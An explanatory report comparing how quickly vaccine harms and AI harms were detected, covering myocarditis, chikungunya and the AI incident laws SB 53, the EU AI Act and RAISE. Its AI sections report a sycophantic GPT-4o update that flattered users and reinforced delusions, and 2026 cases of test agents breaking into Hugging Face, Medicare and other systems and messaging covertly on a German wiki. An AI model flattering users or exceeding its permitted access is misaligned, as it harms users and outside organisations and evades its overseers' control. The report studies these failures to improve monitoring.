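An alert to doctors in mid-April would have come about six weeks before the guidance of 28 May, a period in which Americans received roughly 90 million doses. The alert would not have prevented most of the resulting myocarditis cases, since the agencies kept recommending vaccination after they had the full data, but patients with chest pain might have been diagnosed sooner and told to rest. Doctors would also have had the alert before 10 May, when the FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine for ages 12 to 15 in an announcement that did not mention myocarditis.

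### The alert that the CDC did not send

In May the CDC prepared to warn doctors through its Health Alert Network, which sends urgent messages to clinicians and health departments. Walensky approved of a draft on 23 May. The next day, draft notes from a VaST meeting recorded a VAERS signal for ages 16 to 17 and 18 to 24.

The FDA's acting head, Janet Woodcock, told Walensky that the agency did not agree to the alert as written, and by 26 May officials knew that it would not go out. The CDC decided to post guidance on its website instead. On 27 May Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, questioned posting even that if myocarditis had "not actually signaled". VaST had already answered that point in its notes of 24 May, though Marks may not have seen them. A CDC official had written in an email that people did not want to appear alarmist.

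The guidance published on 28 May reported increased cases of myocarditis after mRNA vaccination. It left out a sentence from the draft that advised doctors to consider keeping patients out of competitive sport for at least three months because of concern about sudden cardiac events.

The records support a narrower criticism than the conclusion by Johnson's staff that officials knew of the risk and withheld a formal warning for months. Dropping the alert delayed the warning by a few days and considerably reduced its reach, because doctors had to find the web page for themselves. The longer delay, from February to May, came from slow exchanges with Israel and from waiting for American systems that were poorly suited to finding the problem. The emails show that officials disagreed about whether a signal existed and worried about public alarm, but not that they were convinced before late May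 that the vaccines caused myocarditis.

The National Academies' case study of the episode reaches no conclusion on whether the warning was late. It sets out the sequence of events using only public documents, with the caveat that these may not capture the agencies' internal deliberations, which are now central to the dispute.

### The data-mining report of 2026

In a second interim report, published in April 2026, Johnson's staff alleged that in early 2021 FDA officials learned of a better data-mining method and declined to adopt it, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026). In the passage quoted by The Fulcrum, the staff say flaws in the FDA's existing method "masked dozens of statistically significant adverse events" that Ana Szarfman had found. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Unmasked* (2026) lists three witnesses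 for the accompanying hearing, none from the FDA or the CDC.

Data mining of VAERS compares the share of one vaccine's reports that mention an illness with the share for other vaccines. An excess can be masked when two similar vaccines both cause the illness and supply a large part of all reports, because each raises the baseline for the other.

But the method counts reports, not vaccinated people, so an alert shows only that an illness makes up an unusual share of the reports. Dozens of alerts would have needed checking, and most might have been false alarms. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot project that examined about 500 statistical signals from British general practice records. Reviewers dismissed more than 400 at the first stage, and the project found no new adverse reactions. A better method could have given the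 FDA an earlier reason to look at myocarditis, but Israel and the military had given it one anyway.

### A replay in South Korea

South Korea had no weekly or monthly sequential testing during its rollout. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what such testing would have detected. They linked the national vaccination registry to health insurance claims. The data covered more than 43 million people who received the original vaccines and 6.3 million who received the later bivalent vaccines, which targeted two strains of the virus.

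The researchers replayed the data month by month, using only the claims in the database by each date. They ran Kulldorff's maximised test separately for each age group, dose and type of vaccine. Expected counts came from 2018 or 2019, and a signal required at least two cases. The outcomes were myocarditis, anaphylaxis and heart attack. To check for false alarms, they also tested colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that vaccines should not affect.

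Neither heart attack nor diverticulitis produced a signal. Anaphylaxis produced signals from 30 April 2021, and the one for mRNA vaccines in people aged 40 to 64 took only about 80,000 doses. Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines produced a signal on 30 September 2021 in people aged 18 to 39, with 11 cases after a first dose and 7 after a second. Judging from the expected counts, the data by then covered the equivalent of about a million first doses followed through the whole risk window. The signal for ages 12 to 17 came in January 2022.

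Korea's health agency recognised myocarditis as a harm of mRNA vaccines on 14 March 2022, five and a half months after the replay's first signal in September 2021. The replay probably overstates the time monitoring would have gained. That signal came three months after the FDA's warning, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that foreign reports may have led Korean doctors to diagnose more myocarditis. Consistent with this, the rate ratio in people aged 18 to 39 at the end of the study was higher after the first dose (7.9) than after the second (5.8), the reverse of the pattern in the US and the Nordic countries. A live system might also have been slower, because claims can take three to six months or longer to become available.

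The team did not analyse men and women separately, although doing so would have made the excess easier to see. It also did not correct for testing so many groups. A signal for a protein-based vaccine in people aged 40 to 64 was based on two cases after each dose, though the health agency later listed myocarditis as a possible harm of that vaccine too.

### Alarms that faded

More sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms. The FDA's sequential tests of the Pfizer vaccine in Americans aged 65 and over raised signals for heart attack and other conditions. Jeong and colleagues noted that all of these signals disappeared once analysts adjusted for time trends and for the pandemic's effect on background rates.

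The best-known false alarm came from the VSD. On 13 January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced a signal for ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's bivalent booster. Strokes were more common in the first 21 days after the dose than in days 22 to 42. The agencies had found no such excess in VAERS, Medicare claims, Veterans Affairs records or data from other countries, and they did not change their advice.

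Such a comparison gives the same result whether strokes are unusually frequent in the first period or unusually rare in the second. FDA researchers later examined about 5.4 million Medicare members who had received either company's bivalent booster, roughly ten times as many people as the VSD had followed for the Pfizer one. They found no significant increase in stroke overall. Among those who had received a high-dose or adjuvanted influenza vaccine at the same time as Pfizer's booster, strokes were about 20% more frequent in days 22 to 42, the period the VSD had used for comparison. Giving the two vaccines together may still have a small effect, but the Medicare data do not support the original signal.

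In April 2021 the agencies did not publicize myocarditis because they had found no signal in their own systems. They later published the stroke signal while they still doubted it. Waiting for a signal leaves doctors uninformed, but publishing a doubtful one risks frightening people away from a useful vaccine. In the middle of winter, a needless scare about a booster could lead to deaths among older people.

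### Chikungunya vaccine, 2025

US officials acted after far fewer doses when a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, appeared to harm older travellers. The FDA approved the vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus, in November 2023. On 25 February 2025 the CDC announced that it was investigating heart or neurological problems in five people aged 65 and over who had gone to hospital after vaccination. It told doctors to discuss the risks with each traveller.

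That was 474 days after approval, more than twice as long as the FDA took to add its myocarditis warning. But few people had received the vaccine. The National Academies reported one serious adverse event per 1,220 doses in people aged 65 and over, based on six cases, which implies about 7,300 doses in that age group.

The six patients were men aged 67 to 86 with other illnesses, and all fell ill three to five days after vaccination. Three had received other vaccines at the same time. Six cases without a comparison group cannot give a reliable rate. But experts who reviewed each case found no clear alternative cause, and laboratory tests in two patients suggested that the vaccine was the cause.

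The chikungunya vaccine's apparent risk was also several times the highest rate of myocarditis in boys, and its benefit to most recipients was small. The United States had recorded 199 chikungunya cases in 2024, all in travellers, and a traveller could postpone a trip or use insect repellent. In April 2025 ACIP voted to make age 65 and over a precaution for the vaccine and stopped suggesting it to older travellers going to places without a current outbreak. In August the FDA suspended the vaccine's US licence.

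## How long it took to notice harms from AI systems, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began withdrawing a faulty update four days after starting to release it. In 2026 the company took up to eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing websites or running code.) These cases can be compared using the same dates as the vaccine episodes, but the developer usually acts first because it can withdraw a model or stop a test without waiting for a regulator.

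### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, automated tests of the model's answers generally looked good. OpenAI also gave a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one (an A/B test), and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well.

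A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision. Unlike a rare vaccine harm, the model's flattery was common enough for ordinary users to notice within days. The test measured whether people liked the answers, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model was likely to score well. OpenAI had also added such ratings from users to the model's training, and later concluded that they can favour agreeable answers.

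MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that after the release, users noticed ChatGPT agreeing with them on all kinds of subjects, including ones that called for pushback. OpenAI staff watched usage data and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could tell that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came three days after the release began, and the old model was back after about five. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but it is unclear how much their complaints, rather than the company's own data, prompted the rollback.

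ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Fewer than that used the faulty version, because some chose other models and some did not open ChatGPT on those days. If a fifth of them used it, it reached 100 million people in less than a week. American clinics took 19 weeks to give 200 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine.

OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people the update harmed. Staff confirmed a fault in the product, which is a lower standard of evidence than showing an excess of injuries against a comparator. They could act on that evidence because the previous version was available and restoring it had few drawbacks, much as ACIP could fall back on separate injections instead of MMRV. A developer can also end everyone's exposure to an update within a day, which is impossible with a vaccine dose that has already been given.

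### Mental-health crises linked to chatbots

Harm that builds up over many conversations is much harder to date. Journalists and doctors have described people who became delusional, or whose delusions deepened, during intensive chatbot use. Some call this AI psychosis (psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discussed the April 2025 update in response to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling". That update lasted five days, so it cannot explain the cases doctors have seen since.

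Three case reports from 2026 show how hard it is to identify a cause in a single patient. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, February 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought that online media carried coded messages for him. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions seem to have begun before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot may have hindered his recovery without causing the illness.

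*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but Shah and Morrin attributed the episode itself to substance use.

The third patient was a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of confusion, sleeplessness and bizarre behaviour. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had cold symptoms and a low fever, and doctors investigated her extensively for a physical illness.

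Aquilina cited a nationwide survey in which 25% of almost 11,000 teenagers had used chatbots for mental-health support. Even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis, about a quarter of teenagers who develop it would have used one this way, assuming they are typical of teenagers overall. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A delusion that involves a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

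Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that sycophancy and made-up information from chatbots could encourage delusions in already vulnerable people who use them intensively. They called this mechanism provisional.

Nobody has turned these suspicions into a rate ratio or an excess risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. For the seventh, researchers simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and found that chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, especially when they were expressed subtly. Because the users were simulated, the experiment could not show how often real users become ill.

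Counting the published cases requires care. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as number 21 and a review article as number 22 in its table of cases, so the last number in the table is higher than the number of patients.

Individual reports cannot settle the question, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. Among 500 million chatbot users, about 1,900 would have one each week by coincidence. If chatbots raised the rate by 10%, that would add about 190 cases a week, or 10,000 a year. An analyst who knew the exact background rate and could count every case would see an excess of more than four standard deviations in a single week. The same analyst would see nothing unusual in three published cases, or even three hundred.

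Researchers lack data on who used a chatbot, how much, and who then fell ill. Clinicians were the first to notice myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, and they could ask each patient for the date of the last dose. *The Parallel Consultation* found no validated questions for asking psychiatric patients about their use of AI, so researchers cannot measure these patients' exposure accurately. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis, but without a comparator that estimate cannot show how many crises its product caused. A good comparator would be hard to find, because becoming ill may itself lead someone to sleep less, see fewer friends and spend more time with a chatbot.

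The first event in this episode therefore has no known date. There was a public warning by 2 May 2025, when OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns about sycophancy and acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Thirteen months later, doctors were still publishing reports of single cases, and Shah and Morrin noted that most accounts of the problem had come from the news media. The continuing delay between warning and confirmation is the longest so far.

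### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nearly all of these incidents happened while the developers were testing or training models, so the closest equivalent to vaccine doses is the number of test runs, not the number of people using the products. The organisations harmed had not agreed to take part.

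The harm noticed fastest was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents first got into its systems on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed within days and announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked the attack to its agents the next day, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the delay to inadequate monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test.

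The nine-day figure understates the delay, because the agents had been communicating without authorisation since 12 May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of this activity in late May, along with internet access that the agents were not supposed to have. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. Counting from 12 May, OpenAI took 69 days to understand what its agents were doing. Information was also slow to reach the CDC's director, who in April 2021 had only just received the military's reports of myocarditis.

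OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July and by the next day had identified three break-ins, the earliest in April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything. The April events had gone undetected for 12 to 16 weeks.

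Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so the rate is only a rough guide to how often such break-ins happen.

### From Medicare to the minister

The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has the most detailed timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics site on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching through old runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It found no evidence that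 the agent had seen patients' records.

The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the site on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the problem on 19 September, nine days after the email.

In Australian time, 88 days passed between the break-in and the site going offline. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it, and Services Australia took five to act. OpenAI attributed its 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had many other incidents to check, but the site stayed online and vulnerable during those weeks, so someone else could have used the same weakness. Services Australia also needed only five days after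 receiving the email to confirm the problem.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said the company had learned that it was better to tell people even when it had only partial information. US officials had also had to decide whether to share partial information about myocarditis, but a private email about a vulnerable website is much less likely to cause public alarm than a vaccine warning.

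Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training. It had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one example, and it comes from the company itself.

### Incidents that reporters and outside researchers made public

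In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test run by the security firm Irregular, which had also worked on Anthropic's tests. Google did not disclose this until a newspaper asked, and confirmed it on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so Google had known for at least seven weeks.

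Google said it had not needed to announce the incidents because Gemini stopped before doing further damage, which meant that its safety checks had worked. By then, the model had already entered three companies. A spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* that Google had notified the authorities.

In another case, OpenAI's agents spent about two months exchanging messages on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. They may have been the first outsiders to see the activity, but from one small site they had little chance of recognising it as part of something larger. In late August, outside researchers searching the internet for this kind of behaviour found more than 15,000 edits by agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*.

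OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It has not said when it found out, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay passed before OpenAI noticed the incident and how much passed afterward.

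### Who noticed first

| Incident | First known event | First to recognise it | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Late July at the latest | 18 September |
| OpenAI, German wiki | By June | Unclear | Undisclosed | Early September |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Late September |
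| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |

Users noticed the GPT-4o fault quickly because it appeared in their own conversations, but of the break-in victims in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have recognised an intrusion before a developer reported it. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

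For Anthropic's break-ins and the one at Medicare, the longest delay came before anyone at the developer looked at the records. The developers already had them, as the Vaccine Safety Datalink did with RotaShield. In Google's case, the company knew for at least seven of the 16 to 20 weeks between the break-ins and the public announcement.

Some of these discoveries also led to others. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old runs, and OpenAI's search turned up the Medicare incident. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, which probably explains why Irregular warned other developers at about the same time. Because the discoveries were linked and many of the incidents dated from the spring, the series of announcements between July and September does not mean that agents had suddenly become more dangerous that summer.

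### Harms with no date

Any average of these delays is likely to be too short because it leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet.

Recent incidents make the problem worse because those that take a long time to notice have not been noticed yet. Suppose half of all break-ins come to light after two months and the other half after a year. Six months after a group of break-ins, every known case would have taken two months to find, while the true average would be seven months.

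More cases emerged as people kept looking. After the report on DseWiki, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 more sites that the agents had used between May and July, and told Reuters there was almost certainly more to find, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*. Anthropic reported a fourth break-in after its first three. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing runs going back to November 2025.

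Each developer's incident count depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins like OpenAI's at Australian government sites. That is some evidence that there were none, but the same answer would mean very little from a developer that had never looked.

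## What monitoring of AI releases would need to match vaccine monitoring

CDC analysts could search the VSD for intussusception after RotaTeq without waiting for Merck to search its own files, because the health plans had recorded both the vaccinations and the illnesses. With AI systems, the developer has detailed records of use, while hospitals, police forces and website owners have the records of harm, and nobody routinely combines them.

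The table lists what rapid cycle analysis relies on and how much of it exists for two kinds of AI harm.

| Requirement | Vaccines in the VSD | Chatbots and psychosis | Break-ins by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded exposure | Product and date of each dose | Developer's chat logs | Developer's logs of each run |
| Defined outcome | Diagnosis code, checked against charts | Codes for psychosis, none for a chatbot's part in it | Entry to a system without permission |
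| Background rate | Years of past records | Known roughly for whole populations, not for chatbot users | Not needed if the log shows the agent did it |
| Risk window | Days or weeks after a dose | Unknown, possibly months | The run itself |
| Comparator | Past rates, or members followed over the same period | Users given another version at random | Not needed |
| Linked records | One study number per member | No routine link | Often within one log |
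| Independent analyst | CDC and its research partners | None with routine access | Usually the developer |

### What the logs record and what they leave out

A chat log is in some respects a better record of exposure than a vaccination file, because it can contain every message, with its time and the model version. But a log covers an account, which may not match one person's exposure, since people share accounts, open several or switch between competing chatbots. It is also unclear what should count as a dose. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes news stories about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. A count of weekly users does not distinguish this level of use from a single request.

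The risk window for a vaccine starts on the day of the injection, but a chatbot's effects may build up over months of use. If a developer changes its model every four weeks and a harm takes 12 weeks to develop, each affected person will have used at least three versions, and analysts will struggle to tell which one caused the harm.

Unlike health plans, developers can assign users to different versions at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, health and reasons for using the product, so it avoids the problem the VSD had with unvaccinated people, who were less healthy to begin with. But if all the versions do the same harm, comparing them will show no difference. To find such a harm, a developer would have to vary something else at random, such as a daily time limit.

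A random comparison also requires knowing who fell ill, but chat logs don't record what happens after the user closes the chat. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring of real health outcomes as a long-term goal, because separate organisations hold the data and combining them raises privacy problems. A health plan has records of both vaccinations and later illnesses, but no organisation has both the chat logs and the health records of a general-purpose chatbot's users.

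Outside researchers also need access to developers' data. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which proposes continuous monitoring of AI products, argues that evaluators who depend on a developer for money will reproduce its conflicts of interest. A manufacturer can find a harm in its own product, as Merck did with seizures after MMRV, but VSD researchers could check Merck's result in their own records. Outside researchers have no comparable way to check what an AI developer reports about its users' conversations.

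Some victims never appear in the logs, because a criminal can use a chatbot to defraud someone who has never used one. Criminals also have reasons to disguise their requests or split them among several accounts, so exposure records may be least reliable for the most dangerous uses. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it, which makes past rates a poor guide to future ones.

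When a developer releases a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, anyone can download them and run a copy on their own computers. The developer has no logs of how people use those copies and cannot withdraw them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which developers embed identifiable patterns in a model's output so that investigators can trace harmful material back to it. That would help identify the model behind a known case, but it would not show how many people were using the model without harm.

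### A thousand people in the first week

In July 2026 The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users. If all of them received a new version that harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm about 1,000 people in the first week. RotaShield took nine months to reach 1.5 million doses. If a billion people each opened ChatGPT once, spread evenly over a week, the first 1.5 million would do so in 15 minutes.

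A week of chatbot use is not equivalent to a vaccine dose, since many people use the product only briefly and others have used it heavily for months. But at this scale, a risk one-hundredth as large as RotaShield's would harm more people in a week than RotaShield did in total.

With so many users, analysts could also detect a harm quickly if they could see the cases. At the earlier illustrative rate of 20 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, about 3.8 people per million would have one each week by coincidence. To detect an excess of one case per million at three standard deviations above that background, analysts would need one week of records covering about 35 million users, or 3.5% of the total. They would expect about 133 coincidental cases and see about 35 more. But an assumed background rate that was a fifth too low would produce the same apparent excess, and nobody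 knows the rate among chatbot users that accurately.

Comparing two randomly assigned versions avoids that problem but requires more people. For a 50% chance of detecting the difference, about 80 million people would have to use each version for a week, and the test would need health records for all of them. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but nobody has the necessary health records.

A developer can limit the damage by releasing a new version in stages. If 1% of users receive it first, the version in this example will harm about 10 people in a week instead of 1,000. The first stage would probably not reveal the problem, because 10 extra cases on top of about 38 coincidental ones could easily be due to chance. If the new version harmed one user in 10,000 each week, the first stage would produce about 1,000 extra cases, which would be obvious in the health records. Staged release therefore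 protects well against common, fast harms but poorly against the rare or slow ones that vaccine monitoring exists to find.

Once someone finds a fault, the developer can restore an earlier version of the model on its servers in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this does not shorten the time it takes to notice the fault.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The largest published counts of possible mental-health harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI had given its weekly users as more than 800 million at its developer conference that year, which allows a conversion of its percentages into people:

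| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one group, so the numbers should not be added together.

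These figures show roughly how many people in apparent distress are talking to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to care how it answers them, but they don't measure how many of those people it made ill. If 0.4% of users had a psychotic illness unconnected with chatbots, and one in six of them showed some sign of it in a given week's conversations, that alone would produce a figure of nearly 0.07%. The same figure could also arise if chatbots had caused many of the cases and most people with psychosis never mentioned their symptoms to ChatGPT.

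OpenAI explained that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Even if no user had psychosis or mania, a detector that was right about 99.93% of users would still flag 0.07% of them. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rate for ordinary conversations, so outsiders cannot correct for the false alarms.

The weekly percentage also can't be converted into a yearly number of new cases, because the same person may show signs for many weeks in a row and some were ill before they opened an account. A trend over time would be more informative, but OpenAI warned that later estimates may not be comparable because its methods will change. Better detection could then look like a rise in illness, as it did in the VSD's whooping cough replay.

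OpenAI did have a comparator for the model's answers. It estimated that, in difficult mental-health conversations, an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's standards 65% less often than the August version. In a separate test, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These comparisons are evidence that the answers improved by OpenAI's standards, but neither measured whether fewer users became ill.

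OpenAI could learn more from the same detector by comparing users randomly assigned to different versions. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania on the old version, a comparison with about 2.7 million people on each version would have an even chance of detecting a 10% difference. Any difference would still need checking, because a more engaging model might keep distressed people talking for longer, giving the detector more text in which to find symptoms.

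### What the law requires developers to report

California has the most detailed American law on AI incidents now in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

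Four kinds of event count as critical:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

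The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

Under these definitions, a developer would probably not have to report a harm like myocarditis. If an update caused psychosis in 1,000 people in 1,000 different homes, it would be hard to call that a single incident. The break-in at Medicare would probably not have qualified either, since it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 sets no deadline for looking for one.

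Members of the public can also submit reports, through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The section exempts the reports from the state's public records law (full text on the legal website Counsel Stack). From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. According to CalMatters (2025), even the versions sent to lawmakers may omit what companies call trade secrets.

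The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, since serious harm to one person's health is enough. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread breaches of rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the duty applies only if the provider finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. VAERS accepts reports without any such judgement, which matters because a single case of psychosis or myocarditis is seldom enough to establish the cause. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

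Most general-purpose chatbots fall under different European rules. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice also requires monitoring after release, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As signed in December 2025, it gives large developers 72 hours to report after determining that a safety incident has occurred.

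These laws resemble VAERS more than the VSD, because authorities mostly wait for reports and do not count how many people were exposed. California's reports will be rarer than those in VAERS and harder to study. VAERS accepts reports of any illness after any vaccine and publishes the data, so outside researchers can search them for harms that officials missed. European monitoring duties come closer to active surveillance, but the developers do the monitoring themselves. If such a law had covered the Medicare break-in, a deadline of three or 15 days could have brought OpenAI's report forward by two weeks or more, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the incident.

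### Proposals and partial trials

Researchers have mostly proposed copying the passive side of vaccine monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53 passed, recommended adverse event reporting by developers and users and cited VAERS as an example. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues proposed compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for milder ones. They feared that making more reports compulsory would fill the system with poor ones. SB 53's compulsory reporting closely matches their proposal, but its public portal accepts only reports of critical incidents, so the law provides no way to report milder harms.

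For mental health, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposed adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected drug reactions. This could collect cases that individual psychiatrists now publish one at a time, and a standard form could record which chatbot each patient used and for how long. The scheme would still lack a count of all chatbot users, which is needed to calculate how often such cases occur.

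*The Watchtower Imperative* calls for separate baselines by age group, because longer chat sessions might be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. A single baseline for all ages could miss that difference, as the all-ages test missed myocarditis. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argued for formal statistical tests of whether a medical AI tool's data or accuracy have changed since release. They cited a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

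The proposal closest to VAERS is *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a 2025 paper from Berkeley by Dai, Raji and colleagues. It describes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product could report a problem, and an administrator would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use. Existing AI incident databases mainly collect news stories, which are too few and too varied to show how often a particular product fails.

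The researchers emphasised aggregation because collecting complaints does little by itself. The US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but they knew of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery were more effective, partly because so many people posted about the same fault at once. Reports of users' delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time, mostly as individual stories, and led to no comparable action.

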